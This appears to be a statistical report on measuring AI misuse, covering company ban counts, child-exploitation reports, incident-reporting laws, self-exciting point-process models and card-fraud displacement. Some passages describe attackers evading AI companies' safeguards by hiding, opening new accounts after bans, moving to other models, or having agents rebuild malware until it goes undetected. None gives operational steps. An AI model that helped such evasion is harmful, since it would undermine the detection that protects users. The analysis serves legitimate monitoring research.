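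Mengesha and colleagues found some support in total losses to impostor scams, which the US Federal Trade Commission put at $2.7 billion in 2023 and $2.95 billion in 2024. But voice cloning seems to be a tiny part of that total. The FBI attributed only about $5 million of losses in 2025 to cloned voices of relatives in distress, less than 0.2% of the commission's 2024 figure. Unless the FBI missed nearly all voice-clone losses, this kind of fraud could have doubled or disappeared without visibly changing the total.

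### Frequency and cost in insurance

To set a price, an insurer needs the expected loss per unit of usage, which is the number of incidents per unit of usage times the average cost of an incident. Trout and colleagues reported in July 2026 that incidents fell by about 80% relative to usage, but that figure doesn't include the average cost. If the average incident became more than five times as costly, the expected loss per unit of usage rose.

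Trout and colleagues believe that the worst incidents are becoming more serious. They contrast a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 with wrongful-death cases in 2025. Neither involved deliberate misuse, but the potential for misuse has grown too. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. One attack using such a model could cost more than thousands of ordinary scams, but a ratio of incidents to usage would count it as a single incident.

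The incidents may also be strongly correlated. Three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so a flaw in one model could affect many insured businesses at once. A few years without many incidents would then be weak evidence of low risk.

Trout and colleagues list construct validity (whether an index measures what it is supposed to) among the limitations of their comparison. This is a serious problem for any index that mixes harms, account bans and lawsuits. If a company hires more investigators, bans could triple while harms halve. An index that gives the two equal weight would then rise by 75%, although people are safer. Lawsuits may also come months or years after the harm.

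Even with a clean index, past rates may be a poor guide to future losses. The length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, an eightfold increase in a year, so an hour of use in 2025 may involve very different risks from an hour in 2023. Trout and colleagues expect statistical models of past claims to lag behind, and recommend that insurers also base prices on tests of the systems their customers use now.

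They also propose that insurers share data on incidents, including private data from policyholders, and work with AI companies to track how much policyholders use AI. The combined data would cover events and exposure for the same set of businesses, which none of the public sources do. It would suit accidents better than attacks, because when a criminal uses AI to break into an insured company, the relevant usage is the criminal's, but the insurer would be measuring the company's.

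### Numerator, denominator or model

| Case | Events counted | Exposure | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes (Abraham and colleagues) | Incidents in the press | GitHub stars | Denominator and model |
| Attacks on financial companies (Mengesha and colleagues) | Breaches, with or without AI | Attempted attacks (unknown) | Numerator and denominator |
| Deepfake investment scams (Mengesha and colleagues) | Fraud complaints | Scam attempts (unknown) | Mainly the denominator |
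| Voice-clone fraud (Mengesha and colleagues) | Incidents in the press | Adults with a phone | Denominator |
| Insurance (Trout and colleagues) | Incident index | Usage index | Mainly the numerator |

The model is the easiest part to fix. An analyst could rerun the deepfake regression with an index proportional to the stars and report the fitted trend instead of searching the residuals for breaks, but the result would still be a rate per star. For attacks on financial companies, a better numerator may already exist. Mengesha and colleagues note that companies report breaches directly to government authorities, who may have enough data for a classification.

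Attempted attacks and scams are much harder to count. Email providers and phone companies block many of them and could publish the totals. But a better filter would block more attempts even if scammers sent no more, so a denominator based on these totals would have its own detection probability.

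## What can be learned from the counts that AI companies publish?

Unlike outsiders, AI companies have records of which accounts they banned and how much everyone used the service over the same period. But they mostly publish counts of bans and reports, usually without a matching figure for usage.

### The 832 banned accounts

One of the most detailed publications is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), written by Anthropic staff. It analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use. This gave 13,873 observations, and the median account used 16 techniques.

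Each account then received a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the threat the user posed (such as clear intent or attempts to avoid detection), up to 35 for how much the model could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues add the three parts instead of multiplying them, so that someone with working malware but no known victim still gets a high score. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is, not whether an attack will succeed.

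The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the next six. Chance is not a plausible explanation for this rise. The study does not report the number of accounts in each half, but even if the accounts were split as unevenly as 100 and 732, the difference would be more than four standard errors.

Guru and colleagues conclude that more attackers are using AI for cyber operations and that their actions carry more risk. The first claim can't follow from a share. To see what the share does measure, let r be the number of attackers per user and p the chance that Anthropic both detects an attacker and includes the account in the study. With H for medium or higher risk and L for low risk, the odds that an account in the study is in group H are

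odds = (r_H × p_H) / (r_L × p_L)

Usage cancels out of the odds, as it does in the ratio model for stock market orders. The odds rose from 0.50 to 1.28, so if detection and selection changed equally for both groups, riskier attackers became about 2.5 times as common relative to low-risk ones. But the odds would also rise this much if the number of riskier attackers stayed constant and 60% of the low-risk ones gave up or escaped notice.

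Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. They also selected only accounts with enough detail to map, which probably favours people who did a lot. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, which is somewhat reassuring because much stricter selection in one half would probably have raised its median.

The scoring is harder to check. Safety classifiers supply part of the impact score and Claude grades the attacker's technical skill, so an update to either could move accounts from low to medium. If the two halves were similar in size, about 45% of all accounts scored medium or higher. That puts the boundary near the middle of the distribution, where a drift of a few points could reclassify many accounts. Guru and colleagues found that leaving out technical skill hardly changed the ranking of accounts, but all the scores could drift together without changing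 the ranking.

Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high scores. A repeat of the study next year could therefore find a higher share even if attackers behaved the same way.

The share can also rise while riskier attackers become rarer among users. In this example, the total and the two percentages match the study, but the split between the halves and the numbers of users are invented:

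| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the study | 397 | 435 |
| Medium or higher risk | 133 (33.5%) | 244 (56.1%) |
| Users | 10 million | 30 million |
| Medium or higher risk, per million users | 13.3 | 8.1 |

The number of riskier accounts per million users falls by 39%. With this split, that number would fall whenever the number of users grew more than 1.8-fold. The last row still shows only an observed rate.

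### Bans and disrupted operations

The 832 accounts are a tiny part of Anthropic's enforcement. For January to June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts. The earlier figures in the table come from Anthropic's January 2026 edition of the same page and from the editions of August 2025 and February 2025:

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
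|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans grew nearly eightfold between the last two periods. Misuse probably didn't grow that fast in six months, and enforcement seems to have changed. The success rate of appeals tripled, which suggests that Anthropic banned more people by mistake, although it may also have reviewed appeals more generously.

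Anthropic has also changed how it describes bans. In August 2025, its page described bans for violations of the Usage Policy. Since January 2026, the page has also mentioned the terms of service and the rules on supported countries. The total can now include a programmer who does nothing harmful but lives in a country that Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic does not break the bans down by reason, so outsiders cannot remove such cases.

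OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has no total for banned accounts. Google's threat intelligence group publishes reports on attackers who tried to use Gemini, but these are also case studies and do not give regular totals.

The companies' reports on disrupted operations are even less suitable for counting. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and presents its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) is also a collection of case studies. Counting the cases would measure how many each company chose to publish. OpenAI adds that attackers may use several companies' models in one operation, so adding up the companies' cases could count the same operation twice.

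A count of banned accounts misses some misuse. In one of Anthropic's cases, the attacker used a legitimate customer's stolen API key for about three weeks. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models in these cases, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. We don't know how much people used those models, so we can't tell whether this is fewer cases than we should expect.

### Bans per dollar of revenue

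The ban series covers fixed half-years, so it needs a usage figure for the same periods. The best available one is revenue. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, takes it from the company's filing for its stock market listing:

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 11.4 million | 16.5-fold |
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion | 14.1-fold |
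| Bans per $1 million of revenue | 595 | 699 | +18% |

So bans grew roughly in line with the business, and the remaining 18% is too small to interpret because revenue depends on prices as well as usage. If customers paid 15% less per unit of use than a year earlier, bans per unit of use did not change. If they paid 30% less, bans per unit fell by 18%. Anthropic can also ban free accounts, which bring in no revenue and are probably popular with people who expect to lose their accounts. The natural denominator would be the number of open accounts, which Anthropic's transparency page does not include.

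Even that denominator would give only bans per account. The wider grounds for bans and the higher share of successful appeals suggest that the 2026 count includes more bans that did not involve misuse. If such bans make up more than about 15% of the 2026 count and hardly any of the earlier bans, bans for misuse fell relative to revenue.

### Reports of child exploitation

US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Several AI companies publish how many reports they send, so these counts are the closest thing to a data series shared across companies.

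OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, up 69% from 75,027 a year earlier. To divide these counts by weekly ChatGPT users, we need the average number of users in each half-year. *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026) puts the number at 200 million in August 2024, 500 million in August 2025 and 900 million in February 2026. But *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a WIRED article from December 2025, reports that users quadrupled in the year to August 2025, which would put the August 2025 number at about 800 million.

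If the number of users grew steadily between those two Augusts, it averaged about 360 million or 480 million in the first half of 2025, depending on which figure is right. With about 900 million users in the first half of 2026, reports per user fell by 33% from the lower average or by 10% from the higher one. Reports per message probably fell more, because people send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, according to OpenAI findings cited in TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026).

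Reports per user can fall even if abuse per user does not. The previous year's figures show how much detection can change. OpenAI sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024, and the count grew 79-fold over the next year, while users roughly quadrupled. OpenAI told WIRED that it had added capacity to review reports towards the end of 2024, and that more of its products had begun to accept images. It also says that several reports may concern the same user or image, and that it sends supplementary reports on the worst cases.

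Anthropic breaks down its figures by detection method. Until mid-2025 it described only hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with a list of known abuse images. It later added classifiers that recognise new material. Of its 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from the classifier for new images. The hash-matching reports alone are about 21 times the 613 items that Anthropic reported a year earlier, so the new classifier accounts for little of the growth. The comparison is imperfect because the older figure counts pieces of content and the newer one counts reports, and the list of known images may have grown.

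NCMEC's own total is much harder to use. *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 1.5 million reports in 2025 with a link to generative AI, but 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI services and contained no information that anyone could act on. Only about 185,000 fall into categories in which users made, possessed or altered abuse material with AI, tried to make it, or used AI for other exploitation such as grooming. Pfefferkorn notes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies mean different things when they tick the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form.

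### How social media platforms measure prevalence

Meta and YouTube publish counts of the content they remove, but they also estimate how much rule-breaking content people still see. Meta calls this prevalence, and YouTube calls it the violative view rate. Both companies draw a random sample of views, and reviewers check whether the content in each one broke the rules:

prevalence = sampled views of violating content / all sampled views

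Meta samples views, so a video that a million people watched is a million times as likely to enter the sample as one that a single person watched. For some kinds of violation, Meta samples more heavily where violations are likely and gives those views less weight in the average. When violations are too rare for a precise estimate, Meta publishes an upper limit.

YouTube's estimate for the last quarter of 2020 was 0.16% to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000, more than 70% lower than three years earlier. A simple random sample would need about 650,000 views to produce an interval that narrow.

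If a platform catches more bad videos before anyone watches them, removals go up and prevalence goes down. Ban counts, like removals, go up when detection improves. Prevalence still depends on the platform's own rules and reviewers. YouTube has warned that prevalence may rise temporarily after it tightens a policy, because its systems need time to adjust to the new definition.

An AI company could sample conversations in the same way, but misuse may be much rarer than bad videos. At 5 events per million conversations, as in the invented chatbot service, the company would have to label about 220 million conversations to get an interval as narrow, relative to the rate, as YouTube's. To label fewer, it would have to accept a wider interval or sample suspicious conversations more heavily. It should also include conversations that its safeguards blocked and accounts it later banned. If it sampled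 only misuse that got through, the misuse rate would look lower whenever detection improved.

Chatbots also differ from YouTube in who may be harmed. On YouTube, a bad video may harm the person who watches it, so the share of views that go to bad videos measures people's exposure to harm. A scammer's conversation with a chatbot may lead to no victims or thousands, and none of them see it, so a prevalence figure for chatbots would estimate how common misuse is but not how much damage it does.

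### What reporting laws ask for

New reporting duties may not fill the gap. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that only China and the EU had adopted them for general-purpose AI by July 2025. China's rules make companies report illegal content to the government. California has since adopted reporting duties in SB 53.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What companies must report |
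|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies to the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, for companies that sign it | The same incidents, with a first report within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
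| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |

None of these rules requires companies to publish usage alongside incidents or to estimate how many incidents they miss. The EU considers the number of registered users when it decides whether a model poses a systemic risk, but the figure has no role in incident reports. The Code of Practice calls for companies to report patterns they noticed in their monitoring, which can include aggregate data on near misses, but it doesn't call for them to report the share of misuse that their monitoring catches.

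The thresholds also exclude nearly all ordinary misuse. California's law covers catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars of damage. From 2027, the state must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents. A count that is usually zero may be useful as a warning, but it can't be used to estimate a trend in fraud.

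An older law, the EU's Digital Services Act, comes closer. It regulates online platforms and requires regular figures on content moderation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the data classify the company's actions by type of violation, detection method and restriction imposed. The Act also requires platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU, and calls for indicators of how accurate companies' automated moderation is.

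An outsider could calculate a rough European rate from these data, but it would be a rate of moderation actions rather than misuse. OpenAI can take several actions against one piece of content, and it classes warnings as suspensions. OpenAI's data cover ChatGPT and several other products but not the API, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of its service that fall under the Act. An accuracy indicator may measure how often the moderation system acts wrongly rather than how much misuse it misses.

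A count can jump sharply when a new reporting duty takes effect. In 2024 the REPORT Act obliged US platforms to report child sex trafficking to NCMEC. Their trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, and NCMEC attributes the increase to the law.

Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that the US aviation regulator's systems receive reports of 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. With a similar estimate for AI misuse in each period, an analyst could correct the counts that companies publish. Companies may be reluctant to help produce these estimates. The threat of fines discourages people from reporting voluntarily, as Wei and Heim note, and a company with a low detection rate would have to admit how much misuse it misses.

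### The smallest useful set of figures

To fit the model, an outsider needs three things from a company for each month and each main type of misuse:

1. The number of confirmed misuse events, dated by when they happened, under a definition that stays the same.
2. Usage of the same products in a matching unit, such as conversations if the events are conversations.
3. The result of a detection test, such as how many planted or randomly sampled cases of misuse the company examined and how many of them its safeguards caught.

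If the invented service published its 450 events, its 300 million conversations and the test in which it caught 240 of 400 planted cases, an outsider could estimate the misuse rate at 2.5 per million conversations. The 95% interval, allowing for chance in the events and the test, is 2.2 to 2.8. It would widen to between 1.8 and 3.4 if the events came from gangs that produced ten each. The company should therefore publish how many separate actors or campaigns were behind the events, because it knows this better than an outsider could guess from the variance of the counts. It could also list the dates on which it changed its detectors, rules or products, which would take almost no effort.

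Companies that consider usage a commercial secret could publish an index that sets the first month to 100. That would be enough to estimate a trend, as long as the index stays proportional to real usage. Detection figures are more sensitive, since scammers could use them to find the type of misuse that the company catches least often. Using broad categories and delaying publication by six months would reduce that risk, and a scammer who runs fifty accounts already learns a good deal about detection from how many are banned.

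Even if companies published all these figures, half-yearly totals would not be enough, because two years would give only four data points. Monthly figures for each product and region would give the model some chance of separating the effect of growing usage from a change over time.

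## Where does adaptation by attackers break the model?

Monthly figures for events, usage and detection would let an analyst fit the model, but it would still treat scammers like cyclists, who respond to the weather but not to being counted. Scammers notice refusals and bans, and change what they do. This violates several of the regression's assumptions, and more data does not always fix the problem.

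### Safeguards that respond to misuse

The number of bans is an internal covariate, because it depends on earlier misuse. If a company banned fifty accounts on Thursday, that suggests there was a lot of misuse on Monday. A Cox-type model requires misuse events to follow a Poisson process once we condition on the whole record of bans, and they do not. Temperature in a model of bike hires is an external covariate, because hires do not affect it. If we already know Monday's temperature, we learn nothing more about Monday's hires from knowing that Thursday was 18°C.

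The resulting bias can go in either direction. Suppose the invented chatbot service gets either 20 or 40 flags each week, with equal probability. After a week with 40 flags, the company introduces a safeguard that does nothing. The next week has 30 flags on average, so comparing the two weeks would make the safeguard appear to reduce flags by 25%.

Now suppose busy spells last for months, and the company runs extra checks only during them. The checks prevent a fifth of the misuse, so busy weeks have 32 flags instead of 40. Quiet weeks still have 20. A regression of flags on the checks gives a rate ratio of 32/20 = 1.6, so the checks appear to increase misuse by 60%.

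One remedy is to model the intensity given everything that has happened so far:

log λ(t) = log E(t) + β₀ + β₁ × safeguard(t) + β₂ × flags last week

This model is legitimate, but β₁ now has a narrower meaning. A safeguard lowers this week's count partly by having lowered last week's, and β₂ includes that part of the benefit. Forecasting also becomes harder, because a forecast for next month requires predicting how the company will react in the meantime.

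### Effects that wear off

A single coefficient for a safeguard assumes that its effect is the same in every month after the launch. Suppose instead that it halves the misuse rate in the first month and cuts it by 20% in the second. From the third month on it does nothing, because scammers have adjusted. With steady usage, the estimate depends on when the analyst looks:

| Months since launch | Estimated reduction |
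|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 6 | 12% |
| 12 | 6% |

Calendar terms can go out of date too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of accounts active mostly during business hours in mainland China. If a group like this automated its work, the flags on its accounts would spread over nights and weekends, and a Saturday coefficient estimated from last year's data would no longer apply.

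The regressions for bikes and taxis also treated days as comparable draws from one distribution. Shuffling the days would not have changed the estimates. Misuse is different, because each month's attackers are the ones whom last month's bans missed. Suppose 100 scammers use a service, 60 of them careless and 40 careful. Each month the company catches half of the careless ones and a tenth of the careful ones, and nobody returns:

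| Month | Active scammers | Bans | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 34 | 34% |
| 2 | 66 | 19 | 28% |
| 3 | 47 | 11 | 23% |

Bans fall by 68%, but the number of scammers falls by only 53%. The detection probability drops even though the company hasn't changed its methods and no scammer has learned anything.

Attackers learn, and some now do so quickly. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security software had detected its malware and, if it had, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The group was responding to other companies' security products, not to Anthropic's safeguards, but the case suggests that adaptation no longer has to take months. If attackers adjust within days, even consecutive weeks may not be comparable.

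### Bursts of misuse: Hawkes or Cox?

In a Cox process, events are independent once the intensity is given. A fraud campaign breaks this assumption if one success leads to further attempts, or if scammers copy each other. The usual alternative is a self-exciting process, or Hawkes process, in which every event raises the intensity for a while:

λ(t) = ν + Σ g(t − tᵢ), summed over all earlier events tᵢ

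ν is a constant background rate, and g describes how the extra intensity fades with time. The area under g, called m, is the average number of events that one event directly triggers. If m is below one, the average intensity is ν/(1 − m). *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) explains that such a process is equivalent to a Poisson process of background events, each of which starts a cluster. A cluster has 1/(1 − m) events on average.

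Both kinds of process produce overdispersion. Take a quarter with 200 expected flags and ten times the Poisson variance, as in the earlier example of gangs. A Hawkes process and a Cox process can both match these figures:

| | Hawkes process | Cox process |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the extra variance | m = 0.68 | Intensity varies between quarters, with a standard deviation of 42 flags |
| Share of flags set off by earlier flags | 68% | none |
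| Later events prevented by stopping one event | about 2.2 | none |

In a Hawkes process, the long-run ratio of variance to mean is 1/(1 − m)², which gives the value of m. A company would want to know which process it faces, because stopping a campaign early is far more valuable if events trigger further events.

Quarterly totals cannot show whether a process is self-exciting or doubly stochastic, and correlations between days may not either. *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes* (Hawkes, 1971) gives an example of a self-exciting process with the same second-order properties (the variance and the correlations over time) as a doubly stochastic one, so no method based only on those properties can tell the two apart.

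*Common Signals, Spurious Cross-Excitation, and Identification in Multivariate Hawkes Processes* (2026) extends the problem to two streams of events. In its example, a hidden signal Y switches at random between 0 and 1, and the two intensities are

λ₁(t) = 1 + 2Y(t)  and  λ₂(t) = 1 + 2Y(t − ½)

For misuse, Y could indicate whether a new trick is circulating, and the streams could be flags at two companies, where word of the trick reaches the second company's users half a day later. No event causes another, but a Hawkes process with exactly the same mean and spectrum has an excitation strength of about 0.40, where zero means no excitation and one is the threshold for runaway growth. An analyst could easily conclude, wrongly, that misuse at the first company was spilling over to the second.

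The paper also tests for triggering using groups of three events. In its symmetric example, a measure called the third factorial cumulant is zero for the Cox process and positive for the Hawkes process. In simulations, the test detected triggering in 6% to 100% of runs, depending on the settings. The test requires a symmetric hidden signal, whose high and low periods mirror each other. Misuse that is usually rare and occasionally surges is not symmetric, so a positive result would be weak evidence of triggering.

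Other results need stronger assumptions or more detailed data. *Posterior concentration in spatio-temporal Hawkes processes* (2026) proves that repeated observations can identify both the background rate and the triggering function. But the proof assumes that the data come from a Hawkes process and that every repetition follows the same law, which fails when attackers adapt.

*Detecting Mutual Excitations in Non-Stationary Hawkes Processes* (2026) allows the background to change and compares how often an event of one type closely follows an event of another type with how often it closely precedes one. Weekly totals don't show which event came first. Exact times could still mislead in the example of the two companies, because the delay alone makes flags at the second company tend to follow those at the first.

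A good fit is not evidence that one event triggers another. Sanna Passino, Che and Cardoso Correia Perello (2023), in *Graph-based mutually exciting point processes for modelling event times*, applied a Hawkes-type model to London's bike-sharing system, where one person's hire presumably doesn't cause a stranger's. The excitation terms are useful because they pick up busy periods without any terms for weather or season. In misuse data, they would also pick up busy periods caused by product launches and news stories.

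Bans complicate the estimate further because they cut bursts short. *Modeling Animal Communication Using Multivariate Hawkes Processes* (Kang, Schliep and colleagues, 2026) simulated a process in which events both excite and suppress later events. When both effects were strong, the fitted model appeared to systematically underestimate the excitation. A company that bans quickly may have the same difficulty, because a campaign it stops after three events looks much like one that would never have spread.

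### One actor, many accounts

A count of banned accounts overstates the number of offenders if banned people come back. Suppose 100 scammers each last 29 days before a ban and need one day to open a new account. Each is banned three times in a 90-day quarter, which makes 300 bans. The company then improves its detection and catches them after nine days:

| | Slow detection | Fast detection |
|---|---|---|
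| Scammers | 100 | 100 |
| Bans per quarter | 300 | 900 |
| Active days per scammer | 87 | 81 |

Bans triple, while the time that scammers spend on the service falls by only 7%. The number of accounts also grows, so bans per account rise less than total bans, but the per-account rate is no more meaningful. In the records, each ban leads to a new account and then to another ban. This looks like self-excitation, but the company's enforcement determines how quickly the cycle repeats.

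Recent threat reports show that accounts are a poor unit for counting actors. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer that together ran a romance scam, very likely from Cambodia. The operation had separate departments for finding, receiving and pressuring victims. A company that counted misuse separately for its chat product and its API would count this operation in both.

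Anthropic found several clusters of criminal activity that used different tools and seemed unconnected. Its investigators judged from the clusters' methods and aims that they were parts of one operation. That judgement determines whether the same evidence enters a regression as one actor or as several.

Anthropic also says that persistent attackers continuously test its safeguards. That makes repeated attempts likely, but individual cases aren't enough to estimate how often banned people return. The rate is hard to measure because a returning user has a strong incentive to pass as a new one.

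### Hiding and moving elsewhere

The count of detected misuse normally rises when a company improves its detection and falls when attackers learn to hide, which tends to happen just after enforcement becomes stricter. The observed rate reflects both effects.

Suppose a new safeguard persuades 10% of scammers to give up, and the rest become harder to detect. The misuse rate r falls from 5.0 to 4.5 per million conversations, and the detection probability p falls from 0.40 to about 0.27. The observed rate drops from 2.0 to 1.2, so the regression estimates a 40% reduction, four times the real one. Test cases that imitate last year's scams might still give a detection probability of 0.40, which would make the 40% estimate seem correct.

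Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than absolute values when biases are stable. Evasion makes the bias unstable just when the company wants to compare two periods.

Attackers can also switch to other AI models. OpenAI reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort seems to have used AI models, especially Chinese ones, running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI's evidence comes partly from what the user told ChatGPT, though its investigators also found online activity that matched some of the tactics described.

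If the user had not come back with those status reports, OpenAI would have seen only a successful refusal. Some attackers use several companies' models, so one company's misuse rate can fall because part of the work has moved to a competitor or to a private computer. Economists and criminologists call this displacement, and the company cannot distinguish it from deterrence using only its own data.

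### Chip cards and displaced fraud

Payment cards offer a long record of deliberate harm measured against usage. The exposure is the value of all card payments, and analysts express fraud in basis points, where one basis point is $1 of fraud in every $10,000 spent. Cardholders can check their statements, so detection is probably much better than for AI misuse.

Chips make cards harder to copy than the older magnetic stripes do. In the United States, the chip's share of in-person card payments, by value, rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, report how fraud changed over the same year:

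| | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | −21% |
| Remote fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | +34% |
| In-person rate (basis points) | 12.17 | 9.34 | −23% |
| Remote rate (basis points) | about 15.4 | 18.71 | +21% |
| Overall rate (basis points) | 13.55 | 13.46 | −1% |

The remote rate for 2015 is calculated from the other figures. An analyst who saw only the overall rate would think almost nothing had happened. The table also separates usage from risk. The value of remote payments grew by about 11%, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth in remote fraud.

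At the 2015 rates, in-person fraud in 2016 would have been $0.88 billion higher than it was and remote fraud $0.80 billion lower. These amounts are nearly equal, but they don't show that criminals simply moved online, because remote fraud was already becoming more common before the switch. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) reports that the remote fraud rate for debit payments on networks such as Visa and Mastercard rose from 14.3 to 16.9 basis points in the two years before 2015, and by less than 2 basis points in the two years after.

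Hayashi suggests that criminals had little reason to move to remote fraud, because in-person fraud was still fairly easy, and that American merchants and card companies already had good defences against remote fraud. Gerdes and colleagues' figures include credit cards, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the match between the two amounts is weak evidence that one caused the other.

The reduction in counterfeit fraud did not last on those networks. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) reports that the counterfeit rate fell from 9.0 basis points in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, then climbed to 9.1 in 2021. Comparing 2015 with 2017 would suggest that chips cut counterfeit fraud by 27%, while comparing 2015 with 2021 would suggest no reduction, even though far more payments used chips by 2021. Fraud with lost or stolen cards nearly tripled over the same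 six years, from 1.6 to 4.5 basis points, probably because these networks did not require a PIN.

On debit networks that traditionally use PINs, the counterfeit rate moved in the opposite direction, rising from 3.2 to 4.4 basis points and then falling to 1.7 in 2021. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) shows that both trends had reversed again by 2023, when the rates were 8.0 and 2.2. A constant coefficient for chips could not describe either series.

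Displacement looks clearer in Europe. Britain introduced chip cards with PINs between 2003 and 2006. Sullivan, in *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards*, reports that losses from remote fraud grew from £183 million in 2005 to £328 million in 2008. Even counterfeit losses rose, from £97 million to £170 million, because criminals used copied British cards in places that still accepted magnetic stripes, especially abroad. Both kinds of fraud declined after 2008, as more of Europe adopted chips and more online shops added a security check. These figures are losses, not rates, so some of the increase in remote fraud must reflect the growth of online shopping.

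In Sullivan's figures for France, remote payments made up 8.4% of card spending and 61% of card fraud in 2011. Fraud per euro spent was therefore about 17 times as high for remote payments as for other card payments.

British figures for the last decade show attackers changing the size of their thefts as well. The table uses UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026):

| UK card fraud | 2016 | 2025 |
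|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit losses | £36.9 million | £4.7 million |
| Remote purchase losses | £432.3 million | £423.5 million |
| Remote purchase cases | 1.44 million | 3.20 million |
| All card fraud losses | £618.1 million | £594.9 million |
| Card fraud that banks prevented | £986.0 million | £1,333.3 million |

Card fraud losses fell by about a third relative to spending. But the same figures imply that cases per pound spent rose by nearly half, because criminals now take smaller amounts from many more people. Whether fraud appears to be rising or falling therefore depends on whether we count victims or money lost.

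The row for prevented fraud covers failed attempts, which are missing from AI misuse data. Adding prevented fraud to the losses gives the total amount criminals tried to steal, which rose by 20% while the losses fell by 4%. The total still omits attempts that banks did not recognise or record.

Some fraud has grown outside these categories. Losses from scams that trick people into sending money themselves rose from £421 million in 2020 to £576 million in 2025, and a card fraud rate does not include them. It is hard to say how many of these scammers once stole card details, but the card fraud rate would fall in the same way whether card thieves switched to these scams or stopped committing fraud.

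### What the repairs recover

Analysts can relax most of the assumptions that adaptation breaks. Each repair recovers something useful, but none of them separates all the causes:

| Repair | What it recovers | What stays confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients that vary over time | How a safeguard's apparent effect fades | Deterrence, hiding and displacement |
| Change-points | Approximate dates of sudden changes | The causes of those changes |
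| Self-exciting terms | Better short-term forecasts and margins of error | Copying, shared causes and returning actors |
| Grouping by actor | The number of known operations | New operations and missed links |
| Staggered launches | A safeguard's effect on the observed rate | Deterrence and hiding, plus displacement between groups |
| Control categories | Change relative to other kinds of misuse | Switching between categories and uneven changes in detection |

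The time-varying coefficient β₁(t) can be estimated only while some users lack the safeguard. Once everyone has it, the data determine only the sum of β₁(t) and the general trend c(t), so an analyst cannot tell a safeguard that is wearing off from a general rise in misuse.

Change-points suit sudden shifts better than gradual learning by attackers. *Multiple change-point detection for Poisson point processes* (2023) extends the method to self-exciting processes by letting the background rate and the influence of each event differ between segments. This helps when a safeguard changes how bursts develop. But if a new model, a new safeguard and a wave of bans all arrive in the same fortnight, one change-point will cover all three.

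Self-exciting terms can also require more parameters than the data can support. Sanna Passino and colleagues point out that a standard model of London's roughly 800 bike stations, in which every station can excite every other, needs 1,280,800 parameters, which is more than the number of hires in an average month. They reduce the number by making excitation depend on the distance between stations. A company would need a similar simplification before letting every kind of misuse in every country excite every other.

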